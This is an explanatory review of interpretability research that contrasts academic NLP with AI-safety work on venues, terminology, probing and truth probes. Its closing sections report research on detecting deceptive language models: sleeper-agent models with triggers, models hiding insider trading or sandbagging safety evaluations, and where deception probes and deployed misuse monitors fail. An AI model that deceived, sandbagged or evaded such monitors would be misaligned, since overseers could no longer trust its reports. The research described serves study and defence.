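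An ACL rule also discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting to ACL conferences. To keep reviewers from learning who had written a paper, ACL restricted authors from posting preprints from a month before the submission deadline until the decision. Researchers used to posting results immediately had to wait months. ACL dropped the restriction in 2024. The rule can explain only part of the separation, because the main machine learning conferences had no such rule and mechanistic researchers seldom published there either before 2023.

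Training routes differed as well. PhD students, their supervisors and their co-authors all need publications, so it is risky for a student to spend years on work that reviewers may not know how to judge. The mechanistic researcher in the forum thread thought their own kind of work carried this risk because it often produced qualitative findings rather than benchmark scores. Many newcomers to safety interpretability instead came through MATS, the mentoring programme, whose participants spend a ten-week research phase in Berkeley, California, on mechanistic interpretability or another safety subject. That leaves little time to read five years of another field's papers, so the format may have encouraged the advice Casper complained about.

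MATS does have ties to academia, however. It reports that its summer 2024 group contributed to a paper that won a best paper award at ICML and had work accepted at NeurIPS workshops. One participant co-founded Decode Research, a new interpretability organisation.

Funding may also have weakened the incentive to publish in academic venues. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe name Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute. They also mention student societies at elite universities where people discuss existential risk and mechanistic interpretability over free meals. A newcomer who can win a grant with a good forum post has less need to publish a peer-reviewed paper, and without peer review, reviewers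 have no chance to point out missing references. This is a guess based on the incentives, but it fits the timing, since the community grew quickly while publishing very little in academic venues.

Some safety researchers think this picture is out of date. When the AI news site Transformer published an article on the safety community's insularity, one reader replied that most of the critique felt a few years old, because safety organisations now recruit widely. Another wrote that most MATS participants publish at a main conference and that MATS sponsors NeurIPS. Neither gave figures. A third reader, who runs a safety programme, agreed with the article and thought the community put fast progress ahead of checking its assumptions. All three were writing about AI safety as a whole, which includes groups with much weaker ties to academia than interpretability researchers have.

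### Shared workshops

Since 2024, researchers from academic NLP and AI safety have met regularly, mostly at machine learning conferences rather than at ACL's. ICML held its first mechanistic interpretability workshop on 27 July 2024, with organisers from both communities. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Barez, Chan and colleagues defined the subject as reverse-engineering trained networks to understand their algorithms and internal structure.

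The organisers of the next workshop, at NeurIPS 2025, chose a much wider definition, inviting any paper that advances "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them" (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). The 2018 study of grammatical number would have qualified. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, a proposal for a third workshop at ICML 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno say that more than 600 people attended. They planned to encourage debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches, which differ over how completely researchers should aim to understand a model. Researchers from both NLP and safety could take either side, so by then the organisers evidently considered this disagreement more pressing than the one between the two communities.

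Regional meetings also brought these communities together. The New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, or NEMI (2025), met for the second time at Northeastern University in Boston on 22 August 2025. Its founders include David Bau, who gave the first talk at the ICML workshop, and Max Tegmark, who helped to organise that workshop. Andrew Lee's record shows how easily people now move between these venues. Lee co-wrote the paper with Nanda at BlackboxNLP in 2023, presented a poster on the geometry of word embeddings at NEMI in 2025, and then co-wrote the proposal for the ICML 2026 workshop.

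Also in August 2025, Anthropic and Goodfire organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers called "Interpretability: the next 5 years", and asked participants for short discussion papers. Christopher Potts, a linguist and NLP researcher at Stanford, put a draft of his online beforehand so that people outside the meeting could respond. A few years earlier, an exchange like this might well have stayed inside an invitation-only workshop. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defended the field but advised it to "diversify away from AI safety".

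Joint papers are another sign of contact. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, safety organisations such as Apollo Research and FAR AI, and universities including Harvard, MIT and King's College London. They include Casper, one of the community's sharpest critics, and Nanda, one of its best-known members. The authors may not all have worked closely together, but they put their names to the same account of what the field had yet to solve.

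BlackboxNLP has moved towards AI safety research as well. The 2025 workshop in Suzhou had 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts, and its topics included how to evaluate techniques for steering a model's output (BlackboxNLP, 2025). The organisers also ran a shared task in which teams tested mechanistic methods on common problems. They invited a speaker from outside the two Western groups, Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, to discuss whether interpretability could help deep learning get past the limits of scaling.

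BlackboxNLP added a special track to its ninth edition, in Budapest, on whether interpretability results are reproducible and reliable. About four people had raised this concern in the 2024 survey. The reference list for the accompanying BlackboxNLP (2026) reproducibility challenge includes two LessWrong posts alongside papers from EMNLP and BlackboxNLP. Nanda co-wrote one of the posts, which critically examines "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The list also includes the paper by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg from the morning of the 2023 panel.

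## Shared words with different meanings, and different words for one idea

Researchers from both communities now submit papers to the same workshops, but they sometimes use one word for two ideas, or two words for nearly the same idea. This makes it harder to tell whether a new result repeats an old one.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of "mechanistic interpretability", two about methods and two about people. Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, are a good test of all four. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer. When token B follows token A, the earlier head adds to B's vector the information that A came just before it. When A appears again, the induction head finds the token with that information and raises B's score as the next token.

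The narrow technical meaning requires a causal account of how a model's internal states lead to its output. It excludes studies that only observe which tokens a head attends to. Work on induction heads qualifies because researchers have disabled the heads and measured the effect. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while the models predicted artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

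The broad technical meaning covers any description of a model's insides, so it includes that observational study. It still excludes purely behavioural tests, such as feeding a model repeated sequences and checking its predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, uses a similar definition.

In its narrow cultural sense, "mechanistic interpretability" means whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces. This includes induction heads, because Anthropic researchers described them, but excludes Giulianelli and colleagues' 2018 study of grammatical number. They changed a network's activations and measured the effect on its predictions, which easily meets the causal definition. In its broad cultural sense, the term covers all interpretability research, especially on language models. This includes saliency maps, which Olah coined the term to exclude.

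Some researchers want a stricter definition than any of these, one that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads alone would not meet it, because a full explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating two-token pattern and how it gets from attending to an earlier B to predicting B. They add that this standard would rule out most early mechanistic work and that few people have adopted it.

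The philosophers Kästner and Crook ask for something similar in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024). They want researchers to study an AI system as biologists study an organism and work out how the whole system is organised. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on it, and researchers traced this to neurons that respond to both pictures and written words. The explanation is good, but it covers one behaviour and some of the neurons, so it fits the narrow technical definition better than Kästner and Crook's own.

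Even experts apply the word "mechanistic" inconsistently. In a popular guide to the field, Neel Nanda counted activation patching (replacing activations from one run with those from another) as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka wrote in 2025 that academia had not broadly adopted the term, although Saphra and Wiegreffe had already found NLP researchers embracing it. The causal definition seems the most useful of the four, because readers can tell from a paper's experiments whether it qualifies, without knowing anything about its authors.

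### Superposition and entanglement

Casper argued that the safety community had given an old problem new names. Mainstream machine learning researchers had studied "entanglement" since 2012, he wrote, while safety researchers studied "polysemanticity" and "superposition" and largely neglected the earlier work. He also pointed to research on word embeddings and to the neuroscience of "distributed coding". These ideas overlap, but a small example shows that they are not the same. Suppose two neurons respond to an object's shape *s* and colour *c*:

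neuron 1 = *s* + *c*

neuron 2 = *s* − *c*

Both neurons are polysemantic, because each responds to two unrelated properties. The representation is also entangled, because neither neuron separates shape from colour. But half the sum of their activations is exactly *s*, and half the difference is exactly *c*. The network has two features in two dimensions, so there is no superposition. If it also had to represent size, there would be superposition, because it would have three features in two dimensions and at least some of them would have to interfere with each other.

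In *Representation Learning* (2012), Bengio, Courville and Vincent addressed the first kind of mixing. A photograph combines the effects of light, shape and material, so a shadow can look like the edge of an object. They wanted networks to separate, or disentangle, these "factors of variation" while losing as little information as possible. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) gives a more exact definition, in which a linear transformation recovers the factors, ideally from only a few elements of the representation. Neither definition requires more factors than dimensions. But Bengio and his co-authors noted that only a small fraction of the possible factors matter for any one input, the condition later found to make superposition worthwhile.

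"Distributed" is more ambiguous. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this with an example from a 1989 article by S. J. Thorpe, which Casper also cites. Suppose a network must represent 16 items, four shapes in each of four colours, using neurons that are either on or off. A local code uses 16 neurons, one per item. A second code uses four neurons for shape and four for colour, and is distributed in the sense that it represents each property separately. A third uses just four neurons and gives each item its own on-off pattern, which is enough because 2⁴ = 16. This code is distributed in the sense that it represents more items than it has neurons, and only this sense resembles superposition.

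The closest precedent came from language research. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied embeddings that give each word a single vector, even a word like "tie" with several meanings. They argued that the senses lie in "linear superposition":

vector for "tie" ≈ *a* × (clothing sense) + *b* × (drawn-match sense) + ...

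The weights *a* and *b* depend on how often each sense occurs. To test this, they merged random pairs of words into made-up words with two meanings, trained new vectors and compared them with the predicted mixtures. With 1,000 pairs, the average cosine similarity between trained and predicted vectors (1 means the same direction) was 0.91 for GloVe, a standard embedding method. It was still 0.77 when they had merged about 90% of the vocabulary. Another method scored lower, at 0.72 and 0.75.

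Arora and colleagues, writing in ACL's journal, also found that about 2,000 shared directions, with at most five per word, could describe the word vectors in a space of 300 dimensions. This is superposition in the current sense because there are more features than dimensions, which adding up a few senses does not by itself require. One difference is that the vector for "tie" includes the clothing sense even in a sentence about football, while the features in a transformer's activations depend on the sentence.

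Elhage and colleagues added a demonstration of when a network adopts superposition. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

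The geometry shows why rare features can share space. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so if one feature is present with a value of 1, reading its neighbour gives about 0.31 (cos 72°) instead of zero. The two directions further away give −0.81, which the network's last step turns into zero. The remaining error matters only when a feature is present, which is rare. A larger version of the experiment showed that networks can also compute with features in superposition, and researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results.

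All of this concerns toy networks whose features the researchers chose. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much would carry over to real models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses. Polysemantic neurons are only weak evidence for superposition, because the shape and colour example contains polysemantic neurons but no superposition.

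Casper's complaint about credit is largely right. The 2022 paper names two origins of the idea of superposition in neural networks, and neither is the work on word senses. It does acknowledge that superposition "isn't a novel idea", and it discusses disentanglement, neuroscience and compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering sparse signals. Casper thought its discussion of related work much more thorough than that of earlier papers. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) does trace the modern notion to Arora and colleagues, along with work by Gabriel Goh.

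His claim that the two groups were working on the same problem is too strong. Entanglement without superposition can in principle be removed simply by choosing new coordinates, such as the sum and difference of the two neurons. But no change of coordinates can fully separate three features in two dimensions, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which describe activations using more directions than there are dimensions. The disentanglement literature also tended to assume a few important factors, whereas superposition involves many rare ones.

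### Two uses of "faithfulness"

In academic NLP, faithfulness is a standard for explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Suppose a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and a program highlights the words that supposedly led it to do so. A judge might find the highlights convincing even if the model had ignored those words. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argued that people's opinions of an explanation are no evidence that it is faithful.

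Researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly, so they use indirect measures. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes two common ones for highlighted words, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence drops when researchers remove the highlighted words. A drop from 0.90 to 0.30 gives a score of 0.60, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how much confidence drops when they keep only those words. A drop from 0.90 to 0.85 gives a score of 0.05, and lower is better. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available measures rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

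Circuit researchers apply the word "faithful" to part of a model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called a circuit faithful if it performs a task as well as the whole model. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". On average, the model scored the correct name 3.56 points higher than the wrong one. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads that produced most of this difference on its own. To run it alone, they replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages from similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They proposed that the circuit finds the names, rules out any that appears twice and outputs the one that is left.

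The two uses of "faithfulness" can give opposite results, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the whole model follows that rule and favours the correct name by 4.0 points, and a circuit run alone favours it by 3.8. The circuit recovers 3.8 ÷ 4.0 = 95% of the performance. But all the test sentences mention the correct name first, and the circuit only copies the first name. If the names swap places, the model still favours the correct name by 4.0, while the circuit favours the wrong one by 3.8, a recovery of −95%. "The model picks the first name" would therefore be an unfaithful explanation in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, even though the circuit scored 95% on the original sentences.

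Conversely, another circuit might follow the model's real rule but lack some heads that strengthen the answer. It would then favour the correct name by only 1.2 points in either order and recover just 30%, but an explanation based on it would still describe the rule correctly.

Real circuits are sensitive to wording too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests small GPT-2 circuits on variants of Wang and colleagues' task. A circuit found on sentences with filler text had a faithfulness of 0.18 on those sentences, 0.33 on plain ones with two people and −0.18 on ones with three. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that a circuit can agree with the model on one input while computing a very different function. Adding more of the model's connections may then worsen the match on that input while making the circuit more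 like the model overall. The paper calls agreement in the underlying computation "algorithmic faithfulness", which is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg meant by faithfulness.

NLP has a measure similar to the circuit measure. Jacovi and Goldberg describe "fidelity", which is how often an explanation that can make its own predictions, such as a decision tree, agrees with the original model. They point out that using fidelity to judge reasoning assumes that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. The circuit that copies the first name shows how that assumption can fail, especially when the test sentences are too similar.

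Besides good performance, Wang and colleagues required completeness (the circuit contains every component the model uses for the task) and minimality (it contains nothing irrelevant). Completeness was hard to establish because some "backup" heads copied the correct name only after the researchers had disabled the heads that normally do so. The researchers reported that the circuit failed their most demanding tests.

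| Term in academic NLP or older work | Term in safety or circuit research | Where the equivalence fails |
|---|---|---|
| Entangled representation | Polysemantic neurons | Entanglement describes a whole representation, polysemanticity a single neuron |
| Distributed representation | Superposition | A distributed code may have no more features than dimensions |
| Linear superposition of word senses | Superposition | A word vector has a fixed mixture of senses; activations change with the text |
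| Faithfulness of an explanation | Algorithmic faithfulness | Close in meaning, but neither has an agreed test |
| Fidelity | Faithfulness of a circuit | Fidelity compares individual decisions; circuit scores are often averages over a task |
| Sufficiency | Faithfulness of a circuit | One test keeps selected words, the other keeps selected components |
| Comprehensiveness | Completeness of a circuit | One concerns missing words, the other missing components |
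| Feature (an item in the description of the data) | Feature (a property the model represents) | The older term includes properties that people design by hand |
| Contrastive probing | Contrast-consistent search | Mostly holds; the search is one kind of contrastive probing |

Usage also varies within the safety community. Wang and colleagues note that their circuits consist of attention heads and other components, whereas those in *Zoom In* consist of features. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature" and preferred to define it as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular and thought it best not to settle on one too early.

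### Proposals for common definitions

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that mechanistic interpretability researchers still have no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls for philosophers to become permanent partners in the field and help clarify its concepts.

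Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness has already spread beyond academic NLP. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies it to systems that describe a model's activations in ordinary language. The paper adopts their view that faithfulness comes in degrees and adds that a test must be able to prove an explanation wrong.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more formally, relative to a particular model, a set of interventions and a tolerance. First, the explanation must predict the effects of the interventions to within the tolerance. If it predicts that removing a word will lower the model's confidence by 0.30, and the actual drop is 0.28, it meets this condition with a tolerance of 0.05. Second, developers must have trained or otherwise prepared the model for the altered states that the test creates. This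 would probably disqualify Wang and colleagues' test, because nobody trained GPT-2 to work with most of its attention heads replaced by averages. The second condition suits models designed to be interpretable, but it is very restrictive for existing ones. Even without it, stating the interventions and the tolerance would help readers see which kind of faithfulness a paper had measured.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two models share an interpretation, which avoids having to define a valid one. They count two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, and they estimate this from how similar the models' internal representations are. Their method could show that two transformers solve a task in the same way, but researchers would still have to find out how they solve it.

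## Probing: reading information from a model's activations

Jacob Andreas joked about people reinventing probing, so the method is a good test of whether safety researchers missed earlier lessons. Between 2018 and 2020, NLP researchers found several ways probe results can be misleading and devised checks for them. Safety researchers then used probes for other purposes, first to test whether a model's statements match what it internally represents as true, and later to monitor models in use.

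### How to train a probe

Researchers start with texts whose labels they know, such as sentences with singular or plural subjects. They run each text through the model and save the activations at a chosen layer and token. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. A linear probe then turns each list of activations *h* into one score:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *w* is a direction in activation space, *w* · *h* is the weighted sum it specifies, and *b* is a constant. A positive score means "plural". Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the logistic loss, the measure that *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses to train probes for sabotage and deception:

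loss = average of log(1 + e^(−*y* × score))

where *y* is 1 for plural sentences and −1 for singular ones. The loss is small when scores have the correct sign and large when they are far off in the wrong direction.

The "plural subject" direction (0.6, 0.8) from the first section gave 2.0 for "The keys to the cabinet" and −0.2 for "The key to the cabinet". With *b* at zero, the two losses are 0.13 and 0.60, which average 0.36. Lowering *b* to −0.9 changes the scores to 1.1 and −1.1 and reduces the average loss to 0.29. Training consists of many small improvements like this one.

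Researchers then test the probe on new sentences and report its accuracy or its AUROC. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some researchers use a small neural network with hidden layers instead of a linear probe, because it can detect more complicated patterns.

High accuracy shows that the labels can be predicted from the activations, but it does not establish that the model computes the subject's number or that it uses the number to choose the verb.

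### How NLP researchers came to distrust accuracy

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared how much grammar recurrent networks learn from different training tasks. Zhang and Bowman trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, using both the trained networks and an untrained network with random weights. The probe on the untrained network was only 3 percentage points less accurate than the probe on the best trained network. The gap was 8 points for supertags, a set of 1,327 labels for how a word combines with its neighbours.

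A random network has not learned any grammar, but it scrambles its input consistently, so its activations still identify the words. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising which words went with which tags. When they trained the probes on only 1% of the labelled sentences, the probes did worse on the random network than on any trained one, and worse than a rule that gives each word its most common tag. Probes also identified neighbouring words better from the random network's activations than from any trained network's. Researchers have since made the same comparison for sparse autoencoders.

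Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure memorisation. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in all sentences, so "run" might always be an adverb. The tags mean nothing, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

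Suppose two probes each label 1,000 test words. Probe A gets 950 real tags and 600 random tags right, so its selectivity is 35 points. Probe B gets 960 and 930 right, a selectivity of 3 points. B is slightly more accurate on the real tags, but it does almost as well on the random ones, so its 96% accuracy is weak evidence that the activations encode parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang found almost this pattern in ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

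Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes individual words easier to identify.

Other NLP researchers agreed that probes need controls but criticised this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in a control task, which makes the control unnaturally easy and rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that uses the language model itself as the probe. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.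 A pretrained model can learn random tags whatever representations it starts from, so selectivity is hard to compare across very different kinds of probe.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured effort as well as accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first batch uncompressed. They both train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

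bits = *t* × log₂ *K* − sum over later labels of log₂(probability the probe gave the correct label)

where *t* is the size of the first batch and *K* is the number of possible labels.

For example, 1,000 singular-or-plural labels take 1,000 bits to send without a probe. Suppose Alice sends the first 100 uncompressed, and the activations are so well organised that the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.9. The other 900 labels take about 0.15 bits each, for a total of 237 bits. If the probe has to memorise the labels and gives each correct one a probability of only 0.6, the total is 763 bits. Both probes might reach the same accuracy after seeing all the data, but the first needs much less of it.

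On Hewitt and Liang's task, a probe with two hidden layers had similar accuracies on ELMo's first layer for real tags (97.5%) and random ones (91.9%), but the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones took 515. On the layer below, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still took fewer kilobits to send (173 against 302). Voita and Titov also found that description length changed little across ten probe designs, so the probe doesn't need to be tuned for selectivity.

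Neither measure shows whether the model uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing the information from the activations of BERT, a Google language model. They trained a linear probe for a property and deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes on what was left until a probe could do no better than guess the most common label. They then measured how well BERT predicted words from the edited activations.

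Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56.5%. By contrast, removing information about where phrases start slightly improved BERT's predictions, even though a probe had found those starts with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the most common label. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions. Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but the phrase result shows that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can find in it.

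In this experiment, however, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, so the model may use this information a little. The result for grammatical relations, such as subject and object, is hard to interpret because removing them meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. That left an accuracy of 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions left only 12.3%.

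### Probing for truth without labels

Safety work on probing began with truth, a property that people can't always label. If nobody can check a model's claims, there are no correct answers with which to train an ordinary probe. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to identify what a model represents internally as true without using labels. Their team included the NLP researcher Dan Klein, so the work doesn't fall entirely within the safety community.

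Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), begins by answering every question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimises the average of

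loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after adjusting for bias towards one option. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Prompts full of wrong answers cut the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8%, as expected if it reads something other than what the model is about to write.

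Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy their consistency conditions. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them perfectly. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question contains the letter "z", and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such probes, only that they can exist.

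The team therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews, then looked for the reviews' sentiment in the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, separated banana from shed perfectly. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

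CCS's predictions were also similar to those of principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction in which data vary most. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that both methods find the most prominent feature, which was truth only in some datasets. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair CCS by removing distracting features first. That could help in the banana example, but a method would still need a way to distinguish the model's view from Alice's.

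The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found an even simpler failure, in which a CCS probe learned to detect negation despite the subtraction step meant to prevent this. They trained CCS on LLaMA 30B's activations for plain statements and their negations, and got accuracies of 50% to 57%, where 50% is the minimum possible. In the model's last layer, the probe gave statements without "not" an average probability of 0.968 and those with it 0.035.

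Probes trained with labels did little better. One scored 82.6% on scientific facts but 40.8% on their negations. After training on more data, including negated statements about companies, it scored 52.6% on the negations. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that more data can't fully solve this, because people can only label statements whose truth they know. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" instead of truth would pass nearly any test people could write. Levinstein and Herrmann also adopt the condition that a representation counts as a belief only if the model uses it, which is close to what Elazar and colleagues had tested on grammar.

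### Truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took these failures seriously. They wrote simple statements on several subjects, such as "The city of Paris is in France", along with negated versions, and tested whether a probe trained on one subject worked on another. Their "mass-mean" probe requires no gradual training. Its direction is

θ = (average activations of true statements) − (average activations of false statements)

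In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. A probe that had memorised words about numbers could not achieve this. Training on statements together with their opposites also improved generalisation, which supports Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis.

As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements were improbable, so truth, at least in these statements, isn't just probability. They also tested whether the model uses a probe's direction by adding it to the activations of false statements and measuring how far the model moved towards calling them true, where 0 is no effect and 1 is full confidence. The mass-mean direction from statements about cities and their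 negations scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.33 for an ordinary linear probe's direction.

However, the direction for likely text scored 0.70 in the same model. Marks and Tegmark call this "surprisingly good" for a baseline and suggest this is because truth and probability are strongly correlated in the Spanish test set. The intervention is therefore much weaker evidence for a truth direction than it would seem from the 0.85 alone, and the transfer results are more convincing.

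Marks and Tegmark cite earlier causal work by NLP researchers, including Belinkov, but not Hewitt and Liang, Voita and Titov, or Elazar and colleagues. The two lines of research have since come closer. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer transformer that develops a truth direction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements in its training data. Shauli Ravfogel had co-written *Amnesic Probing*, and Tal Linzen, his co-author on the 2025 paper, had helped to organise the first BlackboxNLP workshop.

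### Detecting deception

Safety researchers next tried to detect models that deceive on purpose. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tested a probe on models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The probe was trained on generic pairs, such as answering "yes" or "no" to "Are you doing something dangerous?", with no information about the trigger. Its AUROC was above 0.99. But these models had learned a fixed response to a trigger, which may be much easier to detect than deception that a model works out for itself.

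Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues used more realistic tests in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two datasets, one using instructions to be honest or deceptive and the other using simple role-play. They tested the probes on situations where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

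Later tests have mostly justified that caution:

- Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes. They improved with model capability across 31 models that had been told to lie. Both probes then got much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. A detector that read the models' written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had verified the beliefs from that same reasoning.
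- von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed, especially at separating correct from incorrect answers by the same character. This is the Alice problem again.
- Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, showed that some models can reliably mislead without stating anything false, so a perfect detector of false statements would still miss some deception.

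A probe can also fail when the information is still present in the activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that when a model always answers truthfully, "this is true" and "this is what I will answer" have identical labels. A probe trained only on such examples may learn the second, in which case its scores will be reversed when the model lies. In the paper's experiments, such probes scored near zero on deceptive models, while probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive answers had an AUROC of 1.000.

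### Probes in deployed models

Companies now use probes to detect misuse because the model already computes the activations, so a probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on other kinds, including prompts of up to about a million tokens.

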